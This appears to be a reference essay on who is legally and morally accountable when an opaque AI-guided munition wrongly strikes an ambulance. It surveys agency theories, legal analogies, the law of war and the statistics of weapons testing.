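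The munition's behaviour is harder to explain than Menace's. Anyone who opens the matchboxes can count the beads and see why Menace tends to play the centre square. An investigator who obtains the munition's weights and its training program can confirm that it follows fixed rules, which is enough to disqualify it as an agent at that level. But she still can't explain why the network identified an ambulance as a launcher. Disclosure can therefore settle how to classify the weapon without helping the next commander predict its mistakes.

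Floridi and Sanders mean less by "agent" than most people do. They count any agent that can cause good or evil as a moral agent, and they call it "accountable" for harm just because it is the source of that harm, even if it doesn't have to answer to anyone. They agree that blaming software would be ridiculous. They count a search-and-rescue dog as a moral agent because it saves lives, even though the dog is only playing a game.

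They judge such agents by a threshold, much like Simpson and Müller's tolerance level. For example, people decide what share of messages a spam filter may wrongly block, and a filter that exceeds this share is bad. An army could likewise withdraw any munition that hit protected vehicles too often, without waiting to establish who was at fault. But armies already withdraw faulty batches of shells without needing to call the shells agents.

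### What we predict and what is there

The philosopher Daniel Dennett classifies things by how we can best predict them. We take what he calls the physical stance towards a volcano, which we explain by laws of nature and causal mechanisms. We take the design stance towards an alarm clock when we predict that it will ring at seven because somebody built it to ring at the time we set. We take the intentional stance when we treat a thing as if it had beliefs and goals. If this lets us predict a great deal about the thing, Dennett calls it an intentional system.

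A commander who has read the manual takes the design stance towards her munition and expects it to find launchers. If it dives on an ambulance and she can't see inside the network, she will naturally fall back on the intentional stance and say that the munition *thought* the ambulance was a launcher. That is a fine description of what happened, but the intentional stance would have misled her if she had used it to predict the strike, because a person who wanted to destroy launchers would have recognised an ambulance. Opacity makes people more likely to talk about a weapon as if it had a mind, which leads them to expect human mistakes from something that makes very different ones.

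*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) treats success with the intentional stance only as evidence of agency. In List's view, an intentional agent really has states that represent how things are, other states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. The munition arguably has crude versions of all three, since it classifies vehicles, has the goal of destroying launchers, and can fly into them. If so, it has them whether or not anyone has read its code. So for Floridi and Sanders, disclosure can turn an agent into a non-agent. For Dennett, it matters if it gives us a better way to predict the machine, and for List it only improves our evidence.

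Even an intentional agent may not be fit to be held responsible. A wolf has goals, but we don't put wolves on trial. Besides the usual conditions of knowledge and control, List requires an agent to be able to judge right and wrong and respond to that judgement. Some organisations meet all three conditions. He discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Philosophers who believe in group agency say the company itself should have been held responsible. A company can have a compliance department, hear objections to what it is doing and give its reasons. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such an organisation "conversable".

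List sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't become conversable too, though he says the first generation of AI systems doesn't come close. Until then, he would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if human legal representatives took full responsibility for them. A reply to him, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring machines to be moral is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability can plausibly fill a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible.

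Such grounds seem to exist in the ambulance case. The army and the firm can give reasons, pay compensation and change their procedures. If the blame we can fairly put on the commander and the procurement officials seems too small for three deaths, the army is a much better candidate for the remaining blame than the munition.

An opaque machine is an especially poor candidate for being held accountable. The opacity that tempts us to treat it as an agent also prevents it from giving anyone its reasons, which is most of what being answerable involves. The available sanctions aren't promising either. In later work, Floridi suggests modifying, isolating or deleting a harmful artificial agent, much as antivirus software does with infected files, and he compares this to building higher banks along a river that floods. A 2017 report for the European Parliament, which List quotes, suggested that the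 most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" with a duty to make good the damage they cause. But the munition destroyed itself in the act and owned nothing, and the army would have to pay into any compensation fund it had. The army could and should delete the same network from every other munition, but that would be a product recall rather than a sanction against the machine.

### Weapon, soldier, child or dog

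Lawyers have tried to fit autonomous weapons into existing legal categories. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) shows that the choice of category can determine whether deploying a system is lawful. The law treats weapons as lawful or unlawful in themselves and regulates how people design them. It expects combatants to behave lawfully, and relies on training and the threat of punishment to make them do so. An autonomous weapon is lawful as a weapon because an officer can use it lawfully by sending it only where there are no civilians. But Crootof wrote that such a machine couldn't yet tell civilians from soldiers by itself, as every combatant must, so it would be unlawful to deploy as a combatant.

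People on both sides of the debate over a ban switch between comparing the machines to weapons and comparing them to soldiers when it suits them. Campaigners for a ban compare them to soldiers when they say that robots can't show mercy or stand trial, and to weapons when they point out that states have banned weapons before. Opponents compare them to other weapons that people can aim carefully, and then to soldiers who never get tired or want revenge. Crootof admits to switching in her earlier work.

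Each class directs the demand for an answer to different people.

| Class | Who answers for a wrongful strike | Where the comparison fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon | Whoever launched it, and those who built or approved it if it was defective | The weapon may attack something that nobody chose |
| Combatant or subordinate | The combatant first, and a superior who supervised badly | A machine can't form the intent that a war crime requires |
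| Child soldier | The adults who armed and used the child | The law bans child soldiers to protect the children, and a machine needs no such protection |
| Handled animal | The handler | There is almost no law about animals in combat |

Classifying the machine as a subordinate is the riskiest choice for accountability. When a soldier disobeys a lawful order and shoots a medic, most of the blame falls on the soldier, and the officer in command answers only for poor supervision. If an autonomous munition shoots the medic instead, the officer still answers only for poor supervision, and most of the blame falls on a machine that can't be held accountable. Classifying the machine as a weapon can instead leave the officer answering for an attack she had no way to foresee.

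Animals fall between tools and agents. A Just Security article suggests that they may be the best comparison available, citing the dogs trained to carry explosives under enemy tanks in the Second World War. The dogs acted independently, and people could change their behaviour through training but could not teach them the law of war. Wood's *AI, Trust, and Teaming* draws a set of duties from the comparison. The handler of a combat assault dog doesn't know why the dog does what it does, but she knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and she is responsible for what happens when she takes off the muzzle. Wood wants soldiers who use opaque systems to be handlers in this sense. They should be present while the system is in training, see its mistakes and try to trick it into making more. In the field, they should halt a strike that would put civilians at too much risk.

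Wood rejects the comparison with child soldiers because it suggests more unpredictability than any lawful weapon could have. He also says machines differ from dogs in three ways. An error in one network can occur in every weapon that runs it. Networks make mistakes because of bad data, or data that an enemy has poisoned, rather than fear or frenzy. And armies don't want soldiers to love their machines as handlers love their dogs, because soldiers might risk their lives to save a machine. One soldier reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot.

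A handler gets to know a dog by watching it succeed and fail for years, but a munition explodes in its first successful attack, and if the enemy is jamming it, the handler doesn't even see how it got there. Her experience has to come from trials. If the commander in the ambulance case had sat through all 300 trials in the desert, she would have become very confident in the munition and learned nothing about ladders and roof tubes. Familiarity might have made her more willing to launch. Wood does say that new environments will always be difficult for these systems, so a good handler would have refused to use this one over farmland. But in that case a rule against using the weapon in unfamiliar conditions would protect the medics, and a commander can follow such a rule without any feel for the machine. Frequent retraining makes the problem worse, because each new version of the network is in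 effect a different system that the handler has to get to know again.

Crootof concludes that none of the four classes fits and that states need new law. She adds that an autonomous weapon may not be a single object, since it could be malware or a network of sensors and robots. But she allows different analogies for different questions. A self-driving truck can be treated as a vehicle when we ask whether it was speeding, and more like a driver or an employee when we ask who should pay after a crash. This seems the right way to use the classes, because we don't have to classify the munition before deciding who must check its training data.

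### Stopping it and understanding it

Much of what these comparisons capture is whether people outside the weapon can stop it and whether they can understand it. The table below, which is original to this reference, combines the two. Here, people understand the munition if someone other than its maker can say before launch which kinds of vehicle it would identify as a launcher, and can find out afterwards why it attacked the vehicle it did.

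| | People outside can understand it | Nobody outside can understand it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People outside can stop it** | A supervised tool. The commander answers for the launch and for any failure to abort. | Like a dog on a leash. The commander answers for letting an attack continue when she couldn't confirm the target, and the state for giving her too little to judge by. |
| **Nobody outside can stop it** | Like an artillery shell. The commander answers for where and when she launched it, and the firm for the targeting rule. | Like a dog that nobody has seen outside its kennel, let loose out of earshot. The commander answers for launching at all, and the firm and the state for what they failed to find out. |

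Suppose first that the radio link holds and the commander's screen shows the vehicle, with the tubes on its roof outlined because they account for most of the match. She knows from the manual that long loads cause false matches, so she looks again, sees the markings on the side and aborts. If she doesn't bother to look, she is in much the same position as a drone operator who fires carelessly, and she is clearly to blame.

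Now suppose the link holds, but the screen shows only a grey shape and a confidence score. She doesn't know why the munition chose this vehicle, but she can compensate by being cautious. If she always aborts attacks on vehicles she can't identify herself, the ambulance survives. But some real launchers will survive too, and her superiors may not tolerate this rule for long. She also needs enough time to decide. If this information appears only two seconds before impact, she can't really stop the attack, even though she has an abort button.

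In a third version, the enemy jams the link, but the munition has no neural network. It follows a written rule to attack any vehicle carrying two cylinders more than four metres long. Nobody can call it back, but anyone who reads the rule before launch can see that it also covers plumbers' vans and some ambulances. The commander can compensate by choosing an area without a hospital road or by not launching. Afterwards, a court can compare the rule with the wreck and see that the munition worked as the firm intended.

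In the original case, the commander can neither abort the attack nor predict the munition's behavior well enough to make up for that. In the other three versions, somebody can consider this ambulance, or vehicles like it, and act. Here the ambulance is one of an unknown number of things the munition might attack, and nobody gets that chance after the firm and the state have finished their tests. The only protections left are crude, such as tighter limits on the flight or a default to ditch when the link fails. Investigators also have less evidence. They could have examined what the commander saw and why she didn't abort if the link had held, or checked the rule against the wreck if it had been readable. With neither, they may be unable to tell a defective munition from a reckless launch, and the firm and the commander can each blame the other. The ban Article 36 wants, on weapons whose effects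 users can't foresee, would apply mainly to this cell.

A weapon can move between cells. The munition could be stopped during the nine minutes before the jamming began, but its network was equally opaque before and after. If a court later forces the firm to hand over its training images, investigators may find none of vehicles with loads on their roofs, which would explain enough to warn the next commander. Neither change affects what the munition wants or believes, so although jamming can make a weapon much harder to answer for, it can't turn a tool into an agent.

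### Hard to read is not the same as having a mind

The main objection to letting transparency decide the classification is that something can be hard to predict without being an agent, such as a hurricane. Even if a munition is an agent in some minimal sense, that doesn't make it a moral agent. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* ties moral agency to being accountable for one's behaviour under moral standards, and most things with goals are not accountable in this way.

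This objection applies particularly to Floridi and Sanders. On their account, a contractor could apparently turn a tool into an agent by keeping its source code secret, and a leak could turn it back into a tool. Their test also seems too strict. If neuroscientists could one day write out the complete workings of a brain, we would see each state follow from the one before, as with the beads in the matchboxes, but we would hardly conclude that people had never been agents.

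Floridi and Sanders (2004) have a partial answer in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, which defends levels as a method of analysis, a way of organising what we know about a thing. The choice of level isn't arbitrary, because some levels suit a given purpose better than others. This defence is reasonable, but it counts against calling the munition an agent when we are looking for someone to hold responsible. For that purpose, a description that includes the firm's code and the state's contract is clearly better than one that leaves them out, and at that level the munition just follows rules.

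A weapon that rewrote its own program in the field would be a harder case. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show how people and computers differ, and examines whether such a machine could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. The level of description can't answer that question, but we can trace blame to the designer's decision to let the weapon rewrite itself, just as we can to a commander's decision to launch.

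Opacity doesn't make a weapon an agent, but we can still use the distinction between tools and agents to decide what people owe to those around the weapon. Wood says that current AI systems aren't agents, but he wants handlers to treat them as partners because using an unpredictable system like a hammer would be risky, and perhaps negligent. Similarly, shooting instructors teach people to treat every gun as if it were loaded, even though many are empty, because the rule makes people more careful.

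An officer who has spent years saying that the munition "decided" to attack may forget the "as if" and say the same thing at an inquiry as an excuse. Whether the munition counts as a tool or an agent also affects whether there can be a responsibility gap. List adopts a definition from Himmelreich under which a gap exists only if something that is at least a minimal agent does the harm, nobody else is fully responsible, and a human who did the same thing would have been. If the munition is only a tool, the medics' deaths can't be a gap in this sense, and an inquiry has to find out whether they were an accident or somebody's fault.

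List insists that nobody should escape liability because "the algorithm did it". The simplest way to respect this is to let the comparison with animals add to people's duties but never reduce them. A commander who thinks of her munition as a dog should learn more about its training than a gunner learns about a shell, and should refuse more often to launch it. If it kills the wrong people, she must answer the same questions as the gunner, and others about how she handled it.

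## What the law of war requires commanders and states to foresee

If the commander who launched the munition were tried for killing the medics, calling the munition an agent wouldn't help her. Delegations to the UN expert group seem to agree that humans bear legal responsibility, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute, and only individuals can commit war crimes. Her lawyers would do better to argue about what she could have foreseen, because the main rules on attacks depend on what an attacker expects before launching the weapon.

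### What an attacker has to know

Those rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Many of them also bind states that never joined the treaty, because they have become customary law.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, so a commander has to know what her munition will attack at the particular time and place she uses it. An attack can break the rule even if the munition hits what it aims at. *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article on opaque AI and the law of war, gives the example of an army that fires precision weapons at a whole neighbourhood because one flat in it holds a weapons store. Using an imprecise weapon can also break the rule, however carefully its crew aims. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its crews couldn't direct it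 at specific targets in Zagreb.

Proportionality forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The commander must therefore forecast the harm, which requires at least a rough sense of the numbers. Suppose ten vehicles with long loads on their roofs cross the search area before the munition finds a launcher, and it inspects each once. If it mistakes one such vehicle in a thousand for a launcher, the chance that it attacks one of the ten is about 1% (1 − 0.999¹⁰). If it mistakes one in ten, the chance is about 65%. The warning in the commander's manual is consistent with both error rates. She needs to know the error rate even if lawyers treat the danger of hitting the wrong vehicle under distinction and reserve proportionality for bystanders near a real launcher, as some might prefer.

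The rule of precautions requires the commander to do everything feasible to check that the target is military and to keep civilian harm low. For an artillery attack, she would consider wind, visibility and distance. For a weapon that runs on a neural network, *Algorithmic fog of war* adds how many other people and vehicles are nearby, whether they are helping, resisting or ignoring the weapon, and how the enemy might interfere with it. The jamming was interference of this kind, and the commander knew it was likely, so she should have planned the attack as if she could not abort it.

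None of these rules requires certainty, and people who act reasonably and in good faith don't break them through bad luck. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, endorses the stricter-sounding view that people who can't foresee that an autonomous weapon will engage only lawful targets can't meet their duty of distinction. No weapon is perfectly reliable, so a literal reading of this view would outlaw almost all of them. It makes more sense as a requirement that somebody has good grounds for expecting the weapon to attack lawful targets in the conditions at hand. Nobody had such grounds for this munition over farmland.

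### Reviewing a weapon that changes or can't be examined

A commander can't run her own trials, so she depends on an earlier legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers disagree about whether other states must hold formal reviews, though an indiscriminate weapon is unlawful for them too. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) generally defends these weapons but says states must not outsource the review to companies. The officials who accepted the firm's desert trials came close to outsourcing theirs.

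Reviewers need to know how reliable a weapon is, or how likely it is to perform satisfactorily for a given period in specified conditions. The 300 trials are therefore evidence of the munition's reliability in deserts. A reviewer could have approved it for deserts only, or for areas without roads. People in the field also need to know what reviewers learn. *Algorithmic fog of war* describes a US Patriot air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its designers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so the operators didn't know about them either.

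Opacity makes the review harder because test results are almost all the reviewers have. They could spot a problem with plumbers' vans by reading a written rule, but they can't by reading the network, so they have to think of the vans first and then test for them. A system can also pass its tests using a method that fails in cases the reviewers didn't test.

The reviewers also have no agreed standard for passing a weapon. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon indiscriminate, and finds no agreement among states. Lawyers' rules of thumb also conflict. Some say that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably, while others say that one isolated malfunction doesn't condemn a weapon that performs well overall. A network that is right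 9,999 times and then attacks an ambulance because of its paintwork would seem to fail the first test and pass the second. The second seems more workable, because the first would punish a state for finding and publishing a rare error.

A review covers only the version that the reviewers saw. If a firm retrains a weapon's network every few weeks, the state can require each new version to pass the same tests before any unit receives it, though this is expensive. If a munition learned in flight, nobody could test the changed version before it was used, and the earlier approval would not cover it. Designers sometimes also make a weapon's behaviour partly random so that enemies can't learn to trick it, but this makes the weapon even less predictable. *Algorithmic fog of war* suggests that states may have to freeze the network after development and remove the randomness, even if the weapon then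 performs somewhat worse.

### Whether the law already forbids opaque weapons

*Algorithmic fog of war* goes further, concluding that fully opaque AI is inconsistent with states' obligations even though no treaty mentions such AI. It argues that without some insight into a system, reviewers can't give guarantees, commanders can't take effective precautions, and investigators can't find the cause of an error or the person to blame.

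But the same article accepts that it would be unrealistic to expect a commander to interpret an algorithm when lives are at stake. She needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave, and the article suggests that knowing how inputs relate to outputs would probably be enough. For example, she might know that long roof loads cause errors, but not why. So "fully opaque" has to mean that nobody can predict what the weapon will do, as well as that nobody can read its network's weights. On that reading the conclusion is hard to dispute, but it applies only to unpredictable weapons. A network with unreadable weights but well-measured behaviour could be lawful to launch.

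After an unlawful strike, states have to stop violations from recurring and prosecute the most serious ones. A state that can't discover why its munition attacked an ambulance can't repair the fault, but it can still meet the first duty by withdrawing every munition that runs the same network. *Algorithmic fog of war* mentions withdrawal as a way to comply when a user can't fix the cause. But a state fighting a war it might lose will be strongly tempted to call the strike a freak accident and keep using the weapon.

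### Trying the commander

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires a prosecutor to connect the defendant to a prohibited act and to prove a guilty mind. Even the first requirement is difficult to apply here. The legal scholar Paola Gaeta, whom Bo cites, thinks it unclear whether a prohibited attack caused by an AI system's failure counts as the user's own act. But the commander launched the munition, and courts don't usually excuse someone because something else intervened. If a gust of wind carries a missile into a block of flats, the person who fired it still caused the deaths, as long as a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of result.

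This proviso is hard to apply to an opaque weapon. If the roof tubes caused the error, at least the firm could have foreseen it. If an enemy crew had disguised its launcher and somehow led the network to misread other vehicles, perhaps nobody could have. A court that can't find out which of these happened may be unable to apply the proviso.

Proving a guilty mind is a bigger obstacle. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, so the defendant must mean to bring about the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander would meet this standard if she knew that the munition attacked anything with tubes on its roof and sent it to a depot full of ambulances with tubes on their roofs. The commander in our case wouldn't, because she thought the munition would probably find a launcher or nothing. Bo says the crime of attacking civilians requires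 direct intent, which is even harder to prove.

Lawyers disagree about whether knowingly taking a risk should be enough for criminal liability. Heller (2023) notes that customary law sometimes accepts recklessness, meaning that the person knew the crime could result and went ahead, while the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. Many legal systems also recognise *dolus eventualis*, in which a person sees a risk and reconciles herself to it. In an earlier article on semi-autonomous weapons and AI-supported targeting, *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argues that including these mental states in the crime of attacking civilians would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-powered attack may kill them. But Bo also finds that in most cases, people working with such machines wouldn't meet even this lower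 standard, because the machines change what people can know.

A prosecutor could say that the commander read in the manual that the munition "may misidentify vehicles" and launched it anyway. She could reply that manuals are full of such warnings and that she thought the danger was tiny. If she never thought about the danger, she was at most negligent, and Heller points out that an honest mistake rules out intent, knowledge and recklessness even when it is grossly negligent. Her ignorance counted against her in the moral argument about driving blindfolded, but it protects her in a criminal court, so a commander who skips the manual may be safer from conviction than one who reads it closely.

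Whether a court finds intent can depend on what someone asked a machine to do. In *US v. Coscia* (2017), an American appeals court found that a trader had intended to manipulate a market with an algorithm that placed false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for programs that would do this. The lawyer Yavar Bathaee doubts that a court would have convicted him if he had told a program to maximise profit and it had arrived at the same tactic by itself. The firm in our case trained a network to find launchers, and nobody instructed it to attack ambulances.

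Prosecutors might also look at what the commander failed to do while the link still worked. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, treats failures to intervene as one of the law's critical gaps. It gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that turns on a bus full of civilians while its operator does nothing. It may matter whether the operator didn't notice the danger or saw it and let the attack continue. Bo discusses the same example, according to the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, and she expects courts to deal increasingly with omissions as people move from firing weapons to supervising them. Our commander committed no such omission, because by the time the ambulance appeared, jamming had left her unable to stop the attack.

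Other people may know more about a weapon's flaws than the officer who activates it. In Heller's example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, so involving many people in a weapon can make it easier to find someone who is guilty. The general point is sound, but aiding and abetting is an odd charge here, because it normally requires that someone else committed a crime, and the officer didn't.

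### Command responsibility without a criminal subordinate

Article 28 of the Rome Statute looks more promising because it includes a negligence standard. A military commander is liable for crimes by forces under her "effective command and control" if she knew, or "should have known", that the forces were committing or about to commit them, and she didn't take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. A civilian superior, such as a company executive, must have known or have "consciously disregarded" clear information. "Should have known" seems to describe officials who read the desert trial report and never asked about farmland.

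The doctrine, however, concerns human subordinates. According to Heller, nearly all scholars agree that it doesn't apply between a commander and a machine. Effective control includes the ability to punish, and nobody can punish a munition. The doctrine also requires an underlying crime. *War Torts*, a 2016 article by Rebecca Crootof, explains that it exists to condemn people who fail to prevent crimes or fail to deter others by punishing them, so without a crime there was nothing to prevent. If the commander committed no war crime by launching the munition, her general can't be liable for failing to stop her. The one negligence standard that might fit this case applies only to people whose subordinates commit crimes.

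The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) is inconsistent about command responsibility. It first says that the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies. Later, it offers the doctrine as a key remedy that would make commanders liable if they should have known that a system under their control was likely to misidentify civilians. The first statement fits the text of Article 28. The remedy is attractive, but states would probably have to amend the article to adopt it.

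Command responsibility can still help when someone committed a crime but nobody can work out who. In Naser Orić's case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that prosecutors don't have to identify the people who carried out a crime if they show that those people belonged to a group under the superior's control. If someone on the firm's testing team must have hidden a lethal fault on purpose, the executives in charge of the team might have to answer for it, even if nobody can tell which engineer did it.

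### What the state answers for

A state can break international law without anyone having a guilty mind. It is responsible if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Pacholska argues that the relevant act is the commander's decision to use the weapon, and that because the commander is an organ of the state, the state answers for her even if she disobeyed instructions. This seems right, and it makes attribution easier than people often assume, because nobody has to decide what the munition itself did or why. The Lieber Institute article says it is difficult to attribute an autonomous weapon's unpredictable actions to a state, and Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, suggests that liability may depend in practice on whether the state reviewed the weapon, supervised it and used it predictably.

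Pacholska thinks the main difficulty is establishing that the state broke the law. She imagines villagers fleeing an attack at night, carrying machetes for protection. They approach a military base, ignoring its lights and audio warnings, and a defensive gun system flags them as a threat. In one version, human sentries wrongly confirm that the group is hostile and the commander authorises fire. If the commander could have done nothing more to check, Pacholska thinks it defensible to say that the state broke no law, because an honest and reasonable mistake may not violate the rule of distinction. A claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia and the High Court in London have read an element of intent into that rule. Other scholars treat the rule as purely objective.

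In the other version, the system fires by itself. Pacholska sees a clear breach here, since nobody did everything feasible to verify the target. The ambulance case looks more like this one. The state might call the strike a malfunction. Pacholska notes that a simple mechanical failure usually excuses a state, but an overlooked design fault may not. The munition's motor and fins worked, but it attacked the wrong vehicle because of what its makers had and hadn't shown it, which is much closer to a design fault.

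So state responsibility depends less on the commander's state of mind than criminal law does, but her beliefs can still affect whether her mistake counts as reasonable. A state might even benefit from keeping its commanders poorly informed, since a mistake looks more reasonable when the commander had little information. A court could prevent that by asking what the state as a whole knew, including what was known to the officials who had the trial report.

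Pacholska also worries that if the state is responsible only because a commander acted wrongly, commanders may unfairly face charges over complex weapons that passed their review. For future weapons that could change their own rules, she proposes treating the machine as an agent of the state, which would make the state directly responsible for its conduct. She means this only as a rule of attribution and doesn't claim the machine would be a moral agent. No state has used the idea, and it isn't needed in the ambulance case, because the officials' decisions are already acts of the state.

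### Whether human mistakes leave the same gap

Soldiers with ordinary weapons also kill civilians without committing crimes. Stop Killer Robots' *Mind the Gap* describes obstacles to holding anyone personally accountable for what autonomous weapons do. Heller answers that these obstacles count against the weapons only if they are larger than the ones that already exist. A soldier commits no war crime if he honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for an enemy tank, or if dozens of civilians arrive at an ammunition depot when his missile is already in the air. The same is true of a drone operator who mistakes mourners at a funeral for Taliban fighters. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. In his view, the only relevant question is whether machines make such errors, for which no one can be held accountable, more often than people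 do.

Bo agrees with Crootof that "[t]he law of armed conflict has a built-in accountability gap", but refuses to treat the gap as inevitable. Armies often call something a mistake when several people were careless, and each of them can blame someone else's intelligence or estimates. Adding software gives them one more thing to blame. Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine error rates cleanly, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and most armies plan to use people and machines together. It is hard to say whose error a strike was if an analyst labeled the training images badly and a tired officer trusted the result.

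In his 2025 rejoinder, Heller says his argument doesn't assume that machines will comply with the law as well as soldiers. He expects them to do well at sea and in the air before long, and in dense cities perhaps never. The state that wants to use the weapon must show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He grants that tests may not predict how a weapon behaves somewhere new but says the same is true of training soldiers, because instructors can't expose them to a realistic fear of death. Machines can also train on far more situations because they don't need to eat or sleep.

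Heller is right that the law that lets the munition's commander go free would also free a pilot who made the same mistake. But the extra training helps only if somebody thinks of the right situations, and the firm's desert trials left them out. By Heller's standard, the launch was also impermissible, because the state had no evidence of how the munition compared with soldiers over farmland. It is less clear who would hold the state to this standard. Weapons reviews are usually internal, so the state that bears the burden of proof also decides whether it has met that burden.

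The two cases also differ in what investigators can learn. They can ask the pilot what he saw, compare his answer with the cockpit video and decide whether his mistake was honest. Heller expects digital traces to help with autonomous weapons too, and finds it hard to imagine someone using one to commit a deliberate crime without leaving a trace of the order. That is plausible, but traces may help less with carelessness, which may consist of a test that nobody ran. A munition can also destroy its own record when it explodes.

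### When full disclosure would not be enough

We can tell gaps in the rules from gaps in the evidence by supposing that investigators have every document, image and message about the munition. If nobody would be liable even then, the gap is in the rules. The table applies this test to the ambulance case.

| Possible defendant | If every record is open | If the records stay closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
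| The commander | Probably no war crime, since she knew only of a vague risk | The same, and nobody can check what she knew |
| Her general | Not liable if no subordinate committed a crime | The same |
| The firm's engineers | Possibly liable if one of them knew that the munition would attack ambulances | Nobody can find out whether one of them knew |
| The state | Probably in breach, because it used a weapon over farmland without measuring its errors there | It can call the strike an honest mistake, and nobody can show otherwise |

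Opening the records would therefore help most in holding the state and the firm accountable, and hardly at all with the commander and the general. The obstacles to opening them are serious. The Lieber Institute article notes that victims who sue often face state immunity, and that the system's design and training data may be classified. Bo reports that nobody has yet prosecuted a war crime that involved an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting, so courts haven't shown how they would handle such evidence.

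Crootof has proposed that states should be liable for "war torts" without proof of fault, to address harms that the rules leave uncovered. The medics' families then wouldn't have to show what the commander believed or why the network made its error. Special regimes for damage by space objects and cross-border harm from hazardous activities are partial precedents. But no general rule makes a state liable for its objects, so states would have to create one.

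*Algorithmic fog of war* reports that several authors reject strict liability in a military context for legal, philosophical and economic reasons. The philosophical objection is strong against criminal convictions, because it is unjust to imprison someone who did nothing wrong, but much weaker against requiring a state to pay damages, as governments and companies do for many harms they didn't intend.

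The scope of the liability is a harder problem. If families still have to prove that the strike violated the law of war, the state can defend itself by saying that it made an honest mistake, and the families are no better off than before. If any civilian harm is enough, states would have to pay for much of what happens in war and would probably refuse to sign. Limiting the rule to autonomous weapons would make it more acceptable to states, but also easy to evade. An army could have a soldier glance at each target and approve it, then say that the weapon wasn't autonomous. It would be better to cover every weapon that relies on software to identify its target, whether or not a person then approves the strike.

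Liability without fault would make the state pay the families and give it some reason to find out how often its munitions make mistakes, but it wouldn't make the state tell anyone what it found. To get the state to disclose its findings, a court or claims body could extend Heller's burden of proof to the period after a strike, and treat a state that withholds its trial report as if it had never tested the weapon.

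## Technical evidence: what testing, explanations and logs can show

If the state does hand over its trial report, the court will read that the munition flew 300 trials over desert and never attacked the wrong vehicle. Someone must then judge how much those trials prove about a flight over farmland. The families will also want to know why the network mistook an ambulance for a launcher, and what the munition did in the twenty-two minutes after the jamming began. Engineers address these questions with test results on how often a weapon fails, explanations of why it fails, and logs of what happened on a particular flight.

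Official discussions tend not to distinguish between these. Marijan finds that in international debates "transparency" covers explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. An army can therefore publish excellent test results and call itself transparent without giving the families any new information about the strike.

### Expecting a mistake and understanding it

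In a 2020 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel calls for military AI to be predictable, meaning that it does what we expect, and understandable, meaning that it does so for intelligible reasons. A system can have one quality without the other. Doctors could predict aspirin's effects quite well for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A system that follows a written rule to attack any vehicle carrying two long cylinders is easy to understand, but a commander who doesn't know which vehicles are on the road can't predict what it will hit.

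Nobody can permanently certify an autonomous system's predictability or understandability at the factory. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, say that neither is static or universally measurable, because both depend on the surroundings and on what the user can understand. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced the 2020 study, said it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce a threshold for either quality. Testers can, however, measure how often a weapon fails in stated conditions.

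### What 300 clean trials prove

Let *p* be the chance that the munition attacks the wrong vehicle in a trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would have a 5% chance of happening, so we set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

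Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in trials.

The bound on the munition's failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. To claim a rate below one in 1,000, an army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and more if any fail.

| Wrong attacks in the trials | Trials needed to claim under 1 in 100 | Under 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 |
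| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| One | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| Two | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

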